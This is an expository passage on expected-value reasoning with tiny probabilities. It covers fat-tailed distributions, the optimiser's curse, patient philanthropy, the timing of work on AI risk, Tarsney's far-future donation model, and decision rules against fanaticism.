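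Chappell also rejected the idea that one side carries the burden of proof. He argued that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so Thorstad cannot treat his own starting credences as the default. Refusing to give a number doesn't help either, he said, because in practice it means giving the possibility no weight. He considers the carols far less credible than the time of perils. Another participant suggested that this is because people want to avoid disasters and will work to prevent them, but hardly anyone wants endless carols.

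Chappell seems right that a low credence doesn't remove a model from an average, and Thorstad seems right that the size of the credence needs support. The participant's point about carols supports Thorstad's demand because it is evidence for one of the two hypotheses over the other.

### How fast probability has to fall

Another participant argued that the probability of an enormous outcome may fall faster than its value rises. If so, the larger an outcome is, the less it contributes to the expected value.

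Let f(x) be the probability density of size x. Sizes between a and b contribute

∫ₐᵇ x f(x) dx

to the mean. If f(x) falls as the inverse square of x, then x f(x) is proportional to 1/x, and every tenfold range of sizes contributes the same amount. Extreme sizes dominate unless the density falls faster than that. Equivalently, the chance of exceeding a size has to fall faster than the size rises. The table shows four power-law densities for sizes of at least 1.

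| Density proportional to | Chance of exceeding x | Contribution from 1 to 10 | From 10 to 100 | From 100 to 1,000 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ | 1/x² | 1.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 1/x^2.5 | 1/x^1.5 | 2.05 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 3 |
| 1/x² | 1/x | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | infinite |
| 1/x^1.5 | 1/x^0.5 | 2.16 | 6.84 | 21.6 | infinite |

If the density falls only slightly faster than the inverse square, the mean still depends heavily on very unlikely sizes. With a density proportional to 1/x^2.1, the mean is finite, but half of it comes from sizes above 1,024, which have a probability of about one in 2,000.

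A reader of Chappell's essay unintentionally gave an example of this boundary. He argued that anyone who thinks a very long future is reasonably likely must assign a suspiciously tiny chance to extinction in, say, the hundredth century. He later withdrew the objection because the risk in century N only has to fall in proportion to 1/N, which doesn't look overconfident. The chance of lasting N centuries then also falls roughly as 1/N, and the chance of ending in century N falls roughly as 1/N². If the future's value is proportional to its length, the expected value is infinite.

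Growth makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose the economy switches to 30% growth, with a constant yearly chance h of dropping back to 3%. A boom of D years leaves the economy e^(0.27D) times as large as it would otherwise have been. The chance that this factor exceeds x is x^(−h/0.27), so the condition holds only if h is above 0.27, which means an average boom shorter than 3.7 years. The mean factor is then

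h/(h − 0.27)

This is 2.2 if h is 0.5 and 10 if h is 0.3. If h is 0.05, so that booms last 20 years on average, the mean is infinite unless something else stops growth, such as a ceiling or obstacles that make a boom more likely to end as the economy gets larger.

### Uncertainty about the tail itself

Defenders of longtermism reply that a forecaster who believes probability falls faster than size rises should be uncertain about that belief too. Suppose she gives 99% credence to a density that falls as 1/x³ and 1% to one that falls as 1/x^1.5. Her mixture keeps the fatter tail, so its mean is infinite, as it would be if she were certain of that tail.

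The mathematics is correct, but the rejoinder's reason for giving a fat tail 1% credence is that nobody can exclude it. This repeats the original argument's second step, with a distribution in place of a growth model, and it needs evidence just as much.

Uncertainty about the tail does not always make the expected value infinite. Suppose the chance of exceeding x is x^(−α), where α is unknown but lies between 1 and 2. For a given α, the mean is α/(α − 1). If every value of α is equally likely, the overall mean is infinite, because values just above 1 contribute without limit. If the probability density of α is instead 2(α − 1), which falls to zero as α approaches 1, the overall mean is 3. Both distributions allow every value between 1 and 2, and no one could determine from a realistic data set which is right.

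### What could count as evidence

Researchers cannot estimate very small probabilities of this kind by counting cases. Checking whether a type of event has a one in a million chance takes millions of comparable cases, and there is only one world economy. The base rates in the historical record are also for the start of faster growth, not for how long 30% growth would last.

Failed predictions are weaker evidence against grand claims than they seem to sceptics, who point out that few such claims come true. If ten projects each had an independent 10% chance of enormous success, all ten would fail 35% of the time. Ten failures would therefore be only weak evidence against a 10% estimate, and even weaker evidence against a 1% estimate.

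Physical limits are better evidence for a thin tail, because they rule out sizes that nobody has observed. Evidence for a fat tail would have to come from a mechanism that keeps working as the economy grows. Firms provide indirect evidence that fast growth doesn't last, since their most extreme growth rates fade fastest.

Robin Hanson has suggested a different reason for probabilities to fall with size. If one person's choice decides the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position, so anyone's chance of being in it should fall roughly as 1/N. This is a principled reason to doubt claims of enormous personal influence, but it doesn't apply to how large an economy will become, because everyone in a large economy can observe its size.

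Forecasters can also test their own credences by imagining a coin that always lands heads if a claim is true and is fair otherwise. Thirty heads in a row would be about a billion times more likely if the claim were true. Someone who would then think the claim more likely true than false must have started with a credence of at least about one in a billion. A forecaster whose credence was really 3 × 10⁻⁴² would still doubt the claim after 130 heads in a row, but few people would.

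### The optimiser's curse

So far we have assumed that the fast model's prediction is either right or wrong. It could also be a rough estimate of the true growth rate. When people pay most attention to the highest of several rough estimates, they are likely to overestimate the rate.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten projects are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst has an unbiased estimate of each, with a standard error of 1. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be 1.54, and with a hundred projects it will be 2.51. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest one is usually too high because choosing the highest favours estimates with large upward errors.

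Forecasters can make the same mistake with growth models. If many researchers build models and a forecaster's average depends mostly on the one with the fastest growth, she has in effect selected the highest estimate. This selection does no harm if her credences already allow for it, but giving a flat 1% credence to whichever model is fastest doesn't allow for it.

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) recounts that Luke Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, who both worked on choosing charities, proposed a Bayesian correction. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sets out his version in its post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He starts with restaurant reviews, where most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over 5 stars from three. A beer-rating site gets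 this result by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With that formula, the three perfect reviews score 3.97 and the 200 reviews score 4.70.

For estimates in general, Karnofsky combines a prior, meaning the distribution a person would expect before seeing the estimate, with the estimate's likely error. If both are normal, the revised estimate is an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate X with standard error s becomes

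X/(1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 with a standard error of 5 therefore shrinks to 10/26, or about 0.4. If the standard error were 1, the estimate would shrink only to 5.

Karnofsky uses this formula against the claim that a huge estimate matters even if it is 99.99% likely to be wrong. Discounting an estimate of X for that chance of error leaves 0.0001X, which still grows with X. But if the estimate's standard error is as large as X, the formula gives X/(1 + X²), a little less than 1/X, which shrinks as X grows. For an X of a million, the simple discount leaves 100, while the formula leaves about a millionth.

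He objects to relying on raw estimates, not to expected value itself. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* similarly objects to treating a well-understood calculation and a poorly understood one as equivalent because they produce the same number. The errors can be large. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid. But anyone who applies the correction has to check that the estimate doesn't already include a sceptical prior, or they will count the same scepticism twice.

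### Why the prior decides

The strong shrinkage comes from the normal prior, which gives almost no probability to true values of 10 or more. A Cauchy prior is a useful comparison because its density far from the centre falls only as the inverse square of the distance. The table uses a Cauchy prior with the same median and quartiles as the normal prior. The standard error in each row is half the estimate.

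| Estimate | Standard error | Revised estimate, normal prior | Revised estimate, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.38 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 | 2.47 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.004 | 2.54 |

With the Cauchy prior, the estimate of 10 shrinks to about 2, five times the result with the normal prior. As the claims get bigger, the revised estimate levels off at about 2.5, because the prior's tail is at the inverse-square boundary described earlier. The revised estimate would eventually fall towards zero if the tail were thinner, and would keep rising if it were fatter.

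Toby Ord made a related objection in the comments on Karnofsky's essay. He agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior, but denied that the right prior is always normal or lognormal. Some health programmes do net harm, and others save nearly as much money as they cost, which makes their benefit per dollar arbitrarily large. Karnofsky replied that he found these priors more reasonable than Ord did, and that most of his argument did not depend on them.

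The prior's width matters as well as its shape. Another commenter, David Barry, took a published figure of $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from the top 5% of charities. The typical cost per life is then about $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ tenfold in cost-effectiveness, and about $4,500 if they differ 10,000-fold. A reader of *How much do you believe your results* similarly concludes that how much to trust a result is extremely sensitive to the distributions a person assumes.

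For growth, the choice of prior can matter more than the model's prediction. Suppose a forecaster expects long-run growth of 3% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, close to the spread in the survey of economists. She then sees a model that predicts 30%, with a standard error of 15 points. If her prior is normal, her expected growth rate rises to 3.1%, and she gives growth above 20% a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁴. If her prior is a Cauchy distribution with the same quartiles, her expected rate after seeing the model is 4.8%, and the probability of growth above 20% rises from 1.3% to about 3.6%.

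## From the size of future growth to the value of an action

So far the forecaster has asked how large her index will become. When she chooses an action, that size matters only if the action changes it or changes what the index is worth. If the world will become 8,000 times richer whether or not she acts, that growth gives her no reason to act.

The value of an action is therefore

value = Σ p × Δ

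where p is her credence in a hypothesis, and Δ is how much better things would go with the action than without it if that hypothesis is true.

Suppose an action would raise the index in year 30 by 1%. The fast hypothesis, under which the index is about 8,100 that year, accounts for 97% of the action's expected value. This equals the hypothesis's share of the mean index, because the action's effect is proportional to the index. The other rows of the table drop the assumption of proportionality in different ways.

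| Effect of the action in year 30 | Share of its value from 1% growth | From 3% growth | From 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the index by 1% under every hypothesis | 0.3% | 2.3% | 97% |
| The same, but no effect under 30% growth | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Adds 0.01 points, worth less the higher the index | 32% | 68% | 0.0003% |
| Raises it by 1% if growth is slow, but could raise or lower it by 1% if growth is fast | 9% | 64% | 27% |

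The second row could describe a reservoir. If the economy has grown to 8,100 times its present size by year 30, people would probably have built a better reservoir by then anyway, so building one today makes no difference in that case.

The third row applies to money set aside for people alive in year 30. With logarithmic utility, an extra 0.01 points does about 6,000 times as much good under 1% growth as under 30% growth.

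In the last row, the forecaster might be considering a law that speeds up a new technology. She is sure it would help a slow-growing economy. In a fast-growing one, she gives it a 50.5% chance of helping and a 49.5% chance of doing equal harm, so the expected benefit and harm nearly cancel. If the chance of helping there rises above 51.4%, the fast hypothesis supplies more than half of the law's value. For effects in year 50, the threshold is only 50.006%. A forecaster with no evidence about the direction may reasonably start from even odds and ignore the fast hypothesis, but very weak evidence can give her reason to count it again.

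### Saving to give later

Donors face this problem when they decide whether to give money away now or invest it first. *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) presents the economist Philip Trammell's case for investing, which is that a later donor will have more money and more knowledge. The fund's growth is easy to calculate, but the value of waiting also depends on what the money can achieve when the donor spends it.

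*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* gives a basic model. Let the fund grow at a rate i and the recipients' consumption at a rate g. With logarithmic utility, the value of a small gift is inversely proportional to the recipients' consumption, so

good done by giving in year t / good done by giving today = e^((i − g)t)

Waiting is better if the investment return, i, exceeds the growth rate of recipients' incomes, g. The post cites real returns on global shares of about 5.2% a year over 125 years. The income threshold for the poorest tenth of the world rose by 2.62% a year over 35 years. If both rates continued for a century, a dollar would grow to $159 but do only 12 times as much good as a dollar given today, because the recipients would be 13 times as rich.

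A yearly risk of losing the fund works like a lower return. A 1% risk cuts the gain over a century from 12-fold to about 4.6-fold, and a risk of about 2.5% eliminates it.

The gain also depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. In the comments, the post's author notes that GiveWell sometimes uses a coefficient of 1.59 instead of the 1 that logarithmic utility implies. With any coefficient above 1, there is a best date to give, and waiting past it reduces the benefit. With the same growth rates and no risk of loss, the best date is when the gift equals about 87% of what the recipients consume in a year. A fund that starts at 1% of their consumption would take about 180 years to get there. After that, the fund is so large relative to the recipients' needs that letting it grow helps less than giving while they are poorer.

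*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard 2025) gives an example in which waiting saves fewer lives. Spending $10 billion now at $5,500 per life saves about 1.82 million lives. Invested at 7% a year, the money would grow to $8.68 trillion in a century. But if the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is today, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the fund would save only 1.16 million lives, because the cost per life would have risen 1,364-fold while the fund grew 868-fold. A return of 7.5% would make the two options equal, so the example shows that waiting can save fewer lives, but not that it usually does.

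The fund will also probably fall short of $8.68 trillion if 7% is the growth rate of its expected value. With independent yearly fluctuations of 15%, the median outcome would be only $2.8 trillion, and the fund would have a 23% chance of reaching $8.68 trillion.

Bouchard adds that poor people could invest the money themselves if they wanted it to grow. Trammell replies that people care less about their later well-being, or about their descendants, than an impartial donor would, so a donor who wants what is best for them all should be more patient than they are. He also says that giving now may be better than waiting exactly 100 years, because his argument requires only that some later date be better than now. In *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, Trammell (2024) finds that in the simplest settings, patient funders spend nothing early on and less patient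 funders spend nothing later.

So the value of patience depends on what other donors do as well as on returns. It also depends on legal risk. Bouchard thinks governments would almost certainly ban such funds if they grew as large as the calculations imply, and a donor who agrees should count a ban as a risk of loss.

Fast growth strengthens the case for waiting only if the fund grows faster than the recipients' incomes. Suppose a donor has 1% credence that the fund will grow at 30% a year for 30 years. If the recipients' incomes also grow at 30%, a saved dollar does as much good as a dollar given today, and the scenario contributes 0.01 to the value of waiting. If their incomes grow at 3%, a saved dollar does about 3,300 times as much good, and the scenario contributes 33.

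### Planning for early or late AI

People who want advanced AI to turn out well have to decide which arrival date to prepare for. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median date for this is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Wiblin reports that Ord's median was still 2038 in August 2026.

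Planning for a single date is a mistake when the spread is so wide. Ord recommends that governments hedge against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared. But he thinks people already working on AI risk may undervalue projects that take five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field or writing a book. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about 20%, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

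A 20% loss is often smaller than the difference between a person's best project and the next best. Ord guesses that a project needing 5 to 10 years would remain the best choice about half the time. He accepts that direct work is worth more now, while few people are doing it. If this makes direct work 50% more valuable than usual, the five-year project has to be worth 1.9 times the usual value of direct work to match it, instead of 1.25 times.

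A 2026 post on the blog Multiplier argues for putting more weight on early dates. In its example, someone chooses between starting a policy job in 2027 and first spending two years on a master's degree, which would make them 40% more effective each year until 2036. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of work equals five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness.

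The post then replaces this single date with estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will be made, based on the views of the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It also multiplies each period by "leverage", meaning how much one person's work could change those decisions.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
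| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without leverage, the degree is slightly better. Someone who starts work straight away covers 60% of the important decisions by 2036. Someone who takes the degree misses the first 15% but is 1.4 times as effective for the other 45%, which is equivalent to covering 63%. With leverage, starting work straight away is clearly better.

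The case for the job therefore depends on the leverage estimates. Multiplier defends higher leverage by arguing that few people are working on the problem now, and that they know which companies, methods and politicians they would have to influence if AI came soon. But it also says the numbers may be totally wrong. A leverage of 1.2 before 2029 would cancel the degree's advantage, so the qualitative arguments may be enough to justify the job even if the factor of 3 is far too high.

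Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that early scenarios have disadvantages too. Later arrival gives people more time to build up money, staff and understanding. The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be if they succeeded:

value of the work = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without a takeover

In their note, Mia and Will estimate that second factor separately for fully automated AI research arriving by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A value of 1 would mean that everything they consider goes well.

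| Arrival of automated AI research | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The 2027 figures are lower than those for 2035 partly because fast progress could let a few people seize power. The 2045 figures are also lower, mainly because authoritarian governments, such as China's, would be more likely to lead.

Mia's estimates are three to five times as high as Will's, but this hardly affects the choice between dates, which depends on the ratio between each person's estimates for the two scenarios. For work to be equally valuable in both, the 2027 scenario would require a 29% larger reduction in takeover risk than the 2035 one on Mia's figures, and a 54% larger reduction on Will's. Someone who also considers 2035 one and a half times as likely as 2027 would need the reduction to be about 1.9 to 2.3 times as large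 in the 2027 scenario to favour the earlier date.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may meet the condition before adjusting for probability, while donors generally have more influence if AI comes around 2035. It tentatively favours even later dates for people trying to improve a future in which no takeover happens. Forethought calls many of its inputs guesses and says it could have reached a different ranking with a slightly different model or on another day.

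So the speed of an AI scenario doesn't determine how much weight it should get in a plan. Someone with useful skills today should give the early arrival of AI more weight than they would in proportion to its probability, and someone whose main contribution will take ten years to build should give it less.

### A donation with effects over millions of years

Tarsney applies the same reasoning to the far future. A donor can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries, which saves about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. This benchmark has a value of 1. The donor could instead spend the money on reducing the risk that civilisation ends, for instance by funding research on dangerous pathogens.

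He counts the alternative's benefits only from the year 3022, a thousand years after his starting date. By then, the donation has raised by p the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists in the part of the universe we can reach. This difference lasts until an event cancels it. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation the donation helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, a new intelligent species could evolve on Earth or a civilisation could arrive from elsewhere. In that case the future may be magnificent, but the donation no longer affects it.

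If cancelling events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). In the cubic-growth model, humanity spreads to other stars at a constant speed, and the value of the donation is

EV = p × ∫₀^T (v_e + v_s × n((t − t_l) × s)) × e^(−rt) dt

The steady-state model assumes that humanity stays on Earth and stops growing:

EV = p × v_e × ∫₀^T e^(−rt) dt

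Here T is the date after which the donation makes no difference, and n(x) is the number of stars within a distance x of Earth. Tarsney chooses mostly cautious values for the parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Rise in the probability that civilisation exists in 3022 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| v_e | Yearly value of civilisation on Earth, in benchmarks | 600,000 |
| v_s | Yearly value per settled star, in benchmarks | 30,000 |
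| s | Speed of settlement | 10% of the speed of light |
| t_l | Start of settlement, in years after 3022 | 0 |
| n | Stars per cubic light year within 130,000 light years, and beyond | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, then 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| T | End of the period, cubic-growth model | 10¹⁴ years |
| T | End of the period, steady-state model | 500 million years |

The figure for p assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if it worked on nothing else. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the 10¹⁶ working hours available in that time. One per cent of that is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney thinks the true figure is probably much higher, because early work should achieve more than the average hour.

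The values for Earth and the stars correspond to 6 billion and 300 million healthy lives at a time. He leaves r open because it is both the most important parameter and the hardest to estimate.

| Cancelling events per year, r | Value with cubic growth | Value in a steady state | Time until 99% of the cubic-growth value has accrued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 | 542 years |
| 0.001 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 | 10,000 years |
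| 0.000135 | 1 | 0.00009 | 74,000 years |
| 0.0001 | 3.3 | 0.00012 | 100,000 years |
| 0.00001 | 33,200 | 0.0012 | 1 million years |
| 0.000001 | 47 million | 0.012 | 5.6 million years |
| 0.00000001 | 450 billion | 1.2 | 1 billion years |

With cubic growth, the donation is better than the benchmark if r is below 0.000135, or roughly one cancelling event every 7,400 years. In the steady-state model, r must be below 0.000000012, or one event in about 83 million years. Tarsney considers the first condition plausible but uncertain and the second extremely demanding. The annual chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could by itself exceed 0.000000012.

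### Why the cancelling rate matters more than the growth

Within the Milky Way, the number of settled stars by year t is about 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ × t³. The integral of t³ × e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴, so the donation's value is approximately

3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶/r⁴ + 1.2 × 10⁻⁸/r

The first term comes from the stars and the second from Earth. If r falls to a tenth of its value, the difference lasts ten times as long on average and settlement has time to reach a thousand times as many stars, so the first term becomes ten thousand times as large. The approximation fails when r is much below 0.00001, because settlers then usually reach the edge of the Milky Way, where stars become scarce, before a cancelling event occurs.

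At the other extreme, when r is 0.01, growth hardly matters. The stars add less than 3% to the value from Earth because a cancelling event usually happens within the first few centuries.

The plausible range of r is also very wide. Tarsney thinks r is probably below 0.01 but sees no clear reason to rule out 10⁻²⁰. The speed of settlement can be at most ten times the value he assumes, because it can't exceed the speed of light. Starting settlement 500 years later lowers the threshold for r only from 0.000135 to 0.000133.

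This result depends on growth being cubic. A cubic curve's growth rate keeps falling, so any constant cancelling rate eventually exceeds it. If value instead grew exponentially at 0.1% a year, it would outpace every cancelling rate below 0.1%, and the donation's value would depend mainly on when growth stopped. Tarsney defends slower growth on the grounds that he is measuring welfare, which economists don't usually expect to grow exponentially even when consumption does.

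### A small credence in a stable future

Nobody knows which model is right or what r is, so Tarsney assigns what he considers minimum credences to the favourable possibilities. He gives the cubic-growth model a credence of one in a thousand. Conditional on that model, he gives a credence of one in a thousand to r being at most one in a million. The combination has a credence of one in a million and a value of at least 47.4 million benchmarks, so it contributes at least 47.4 benchmarks to the expected value.

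The table shows what happens when he adds different favourable assumptions to cubic growth. All other parameters keep their cautious values, r is one in a thousand, and the remaining credence goes to the less favourable cases.

| Favourable assumptions | Combined credence | Expected value, in benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic growth | 10⁻³ | 0.000012 |
| Cubic growth, settlement at 80% of light speed | 10⁻⁵ | 0.000014 |
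| Cubic growth, r of one in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 47.4 |
| Cubic growth, 10²⁵ lives per star | 10⁻⁹ | 1,110 |
| All of the above | 10⁻¹⁴ | 160 billion |

Faster settlement has almost no effect on the value, although it makes up to 512 times as many stars available by a given date. A lower r multiplies the value by almost four million. Assuming 10²⁵ lives per star has an even larger effect, so a large value per star can also decide the result. That figure comes from a scenario in which vast computers capture most of a star's energy and run happy simulated minds.

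The factor of 47 depends heavily on what "stable" means. If r in the favourable case were five in a million instead of one in a million, the donation's expected value would fall to about half the benchmark.

More generally, as long as the value is proportional to 1/r⁴, the most stable futures dominate the average unless each tenfold reduction in r is more than 10,000 times less likely. Few people's credences would fall that quickly, so uncertainty about r strongly favours the donation. Tarsney notes that an unknown r behaves like the unknown discount rate discussed earlier.

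Thorstad asked Chappell for evidence that supports the number itself, and the same demand applies to Tarsney's minimum credences. Tarsney argues that lower credences would be overconfident, because settlement seems technically feasible and later civilisations would have understandable reasons to attempt it. An anonymous reviewer suggested probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the simulated minds and the faster settlement. Tarsney thinks that is far too low but accepts that the evidence is inconclusive.

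### Tarsney's reservations

Some of Tarsney's assumptions favour his conclusion. For example, he gives settled stars a positive value, but a large civilisation could drift between good and bad institutions until its expected value was close to zero, even if it survived. Tarsney doubts that the good and bad possibilities would cancel so exactly, but thinks the worry deserves study.

The donation's effect on survival could also be smaller than he assumes, for example if history is so chaotic that nobody can predict the results of today's choices even decades ahead. If a donor has no idea whether the research makes extinction less or more likely, p is zero and so is the expected value. A small credence in fast growth can't change this, because p multiplies the result under every hypothesis.

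The results for extinction risk don't carry over easily to other long-term projects. Later generations can reverse a reform of institutions or values, or make the same reform themselves. The cancelling rate, r, is therefore probably higher for such projects, and a tenfold higher r can make a project 10,000 times less valuable. Even for extinction risk, Tarsney suggests that the relevant future may be thousands or millions of years long, because the value comes later than that only if r is extremely low.

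On the other hand, his cautious values may be too pessimistic. In the steady-state model, suppose that a $1 million donation reduces the risk of extinction by one in ten billion and that civilisation on Earth becomes 100 times as valuable as it is today. The donation is then better than the benchmark as long as r is below 0.006, even without any settlement of space.

Tarsney's main reservation is that choosing the donation in the uncertain case means relying on tiny probabilities, which he worries is fanatical. Almost all of the 47.4 benchmarks come from a two in 10²⁰ chance that the donation makes the difference to survival, humanity settles the stars and the future is as stable as the favourable case requires. Someone who puts p at one in ten million and considers each of the favourable assumptions more likely than not would rely on much larger probabilities. Philosophers haven't agreed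 on how to change expected-value reasoning to avoid fanaticism, so Tarsney doesn't conclude that the donor should choose public health.

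## Decision rules that limit the weight of small probabilities

Several philosophers have proposed rules that would stop a donor from pursuing a two in 10²⁰ chance of success. Each rule has a drawback, and *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that some drawback is unavoidable.

### Fifty thousand good trades

In their example, someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10²¹.

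Every swap looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas distinguish three possible responses:

- A reckless person would give up any certain payoff for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite one.
- A timid person sometimes refuses a very slightly lower chance of a payoff, however much larger the payoff becomes.
- A person with non-transitive preferences can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

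Everyone has to accept at least one of these, for the following reason:

1. Start with a certain payoff. For someone who isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff makes up for a slight cut in its probability.
2. A finite number of slight cuts can reduce the probability from 100% to any level above zero. The person prefers the new prospect at each step.
3. If their preferences are transitive, they prefer the last prospect to the first. The argument works for any starting payoff and any final probability, so they are reckless.

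For someone who maximises expected value, recklessness means that value has no upper limit. A payoff with probability p beats a certain payoff if it is more than 1/p times as valuable, and if value has no limit, some possible payoff is always valuable enough.

Beckstead and Thomas mostly set non-transitivity aside, although they accept that their results are a reason to take it more seriously.

### Wilkinson's defence of recklessness

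Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that people should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. He imagines a donor who can give $2,000 to either of two charities. One would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and has a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence.

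Wilkinson shares the intuition that the donor should choose the malaria charity, but he doesn't trust it, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a one in a million chance.

His positive case begins with a series of trades like the devil's. His next argument is about scale, and Harris explains it for a general audience in *Summary*. Suppose a person's choices stay the same when every payoff is multiplied by the same number. If they refuse to trade some certain payoff for a tiny chance of any prize, however large, they must also refuse to trade even a minuscule certain payoff for that chance. Somewhere between that tiny chance and certainty, there must then be two almost identical probabilities where they prefer a trivial payoff at the higher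 probability to an astronomical payoff at the lower. To avoid this, they have to treat large and small stakes differently.

Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism have to let their choices depend on distant events they can't affect, or at least on their beliefs about those events. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines versions of this argument, and *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2023) defends it against objections from Russell and Goodsell.

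Recklessness also leads to problems. The St Petersburg gamble yields 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so its expected value is infinite. A risk-neutral player would give up any winnings to play again, so for them the gamble is better than every one of its possible results. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person faces a gamble like this even if they don't calculate expected values, unless they reject the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

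They also argue that reckless people would become obsessed with infinite payoffs. In their example, a future civilisation is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If its members were reckless, they would probably still spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building a utopia.

But recklessness is a claim about every probability above zero, so someone can act on a 1% chance of fast growth and still refuse to act on a one-in-a-trillion chance, whatever the payoff.

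### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the payoff. He argues that in cases like the St Petersburg gamble, people who maximise expected utility will probably end up needlessly "poor and on death's door". This simple rule excludes the devil's last ticket.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold doesn't rule out the fast hypothesis in the running example. If the threshold is one in a million, the forecaster's 1% credence in 30% growth is 10,000 times the threshold, so her mean index in year 30 is still 83. To exclude the hypothesis, she would have to set the threshold above 1%. She would then also have to ignore a 1% risk of permanent harm from an operation, and Wilkinson gives ignoring such a risk as an example of people's poor judgement about probability.

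Worries about fanaticism are not enough to dismiss an ordinary argument from fast growth, but they are a stronger objection to actions that are very unlikely to make a difference. A rule that ignores probabilities below one in a million rules out counting the two in 10²⁰ chance that Tarsney's long-term donation makes a difference, even for a donor who thinks that settlement of the stars is quite likely.

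The main drawback of a threshold is that the result depends on how finely a person divides up the possibilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers this problem inescapable. Suppose the forecaster spreads her 1% credence equally over 200 possible starting years for fast growth, so that each year gets 0.005%. With a threshold of 0.01%, she has to ignore all 200 if she lists them separately, but none if she treats them as one hypothesis.

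### Trimming both tails

Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that avoids this problem. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best, sets aside a small probability ε at each end, and averages the rest. It uses the outcomes it set aside only to break ties. The result doesn't depend on whether the forecaster lists 200 starting years separately or as one group, because the rule removes a fixed amount of probability from each end.

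In the running example, trimming 0.1% from each end lowers the mean in year 30 from 83 to 75. Trimming 0.5% lowers it to 43, and trimming 1% removes the fast hypothesis completely and leaves a mean of 2.2.

Near the cutoff, the result is extremely sensitive to the forecaster's credence in fast growth, which nobody can justify to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. If she trims 1% from each end and raises that credence from 1% to 1.1%, the mean rises from 2.2 to 10.5. For year 60, the same change raises the mean from 5 to about 67,000.

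Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities, including trimming the tails, either leads back to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid or produces circular preferences.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory can reduce the weight of unlikely good outcomes without ignoring them. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, which is the guaranteed minimum, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight. A risk function r converts the chance of getting at least that improvement into its weight. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which turns a 1% chance into a weight of 0.01%.

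If utility is proportional to the index, the calculation for year 30 is

1.35 + 0.8² × (2.46 − 1.35) + 0.01² × (8,103 − 2.46) = 2.87

The theory is attractive because it lets someone dislike risk without valuing additional wealth any less. Ordinary expected utility theory represents both attitudes with the same curve.

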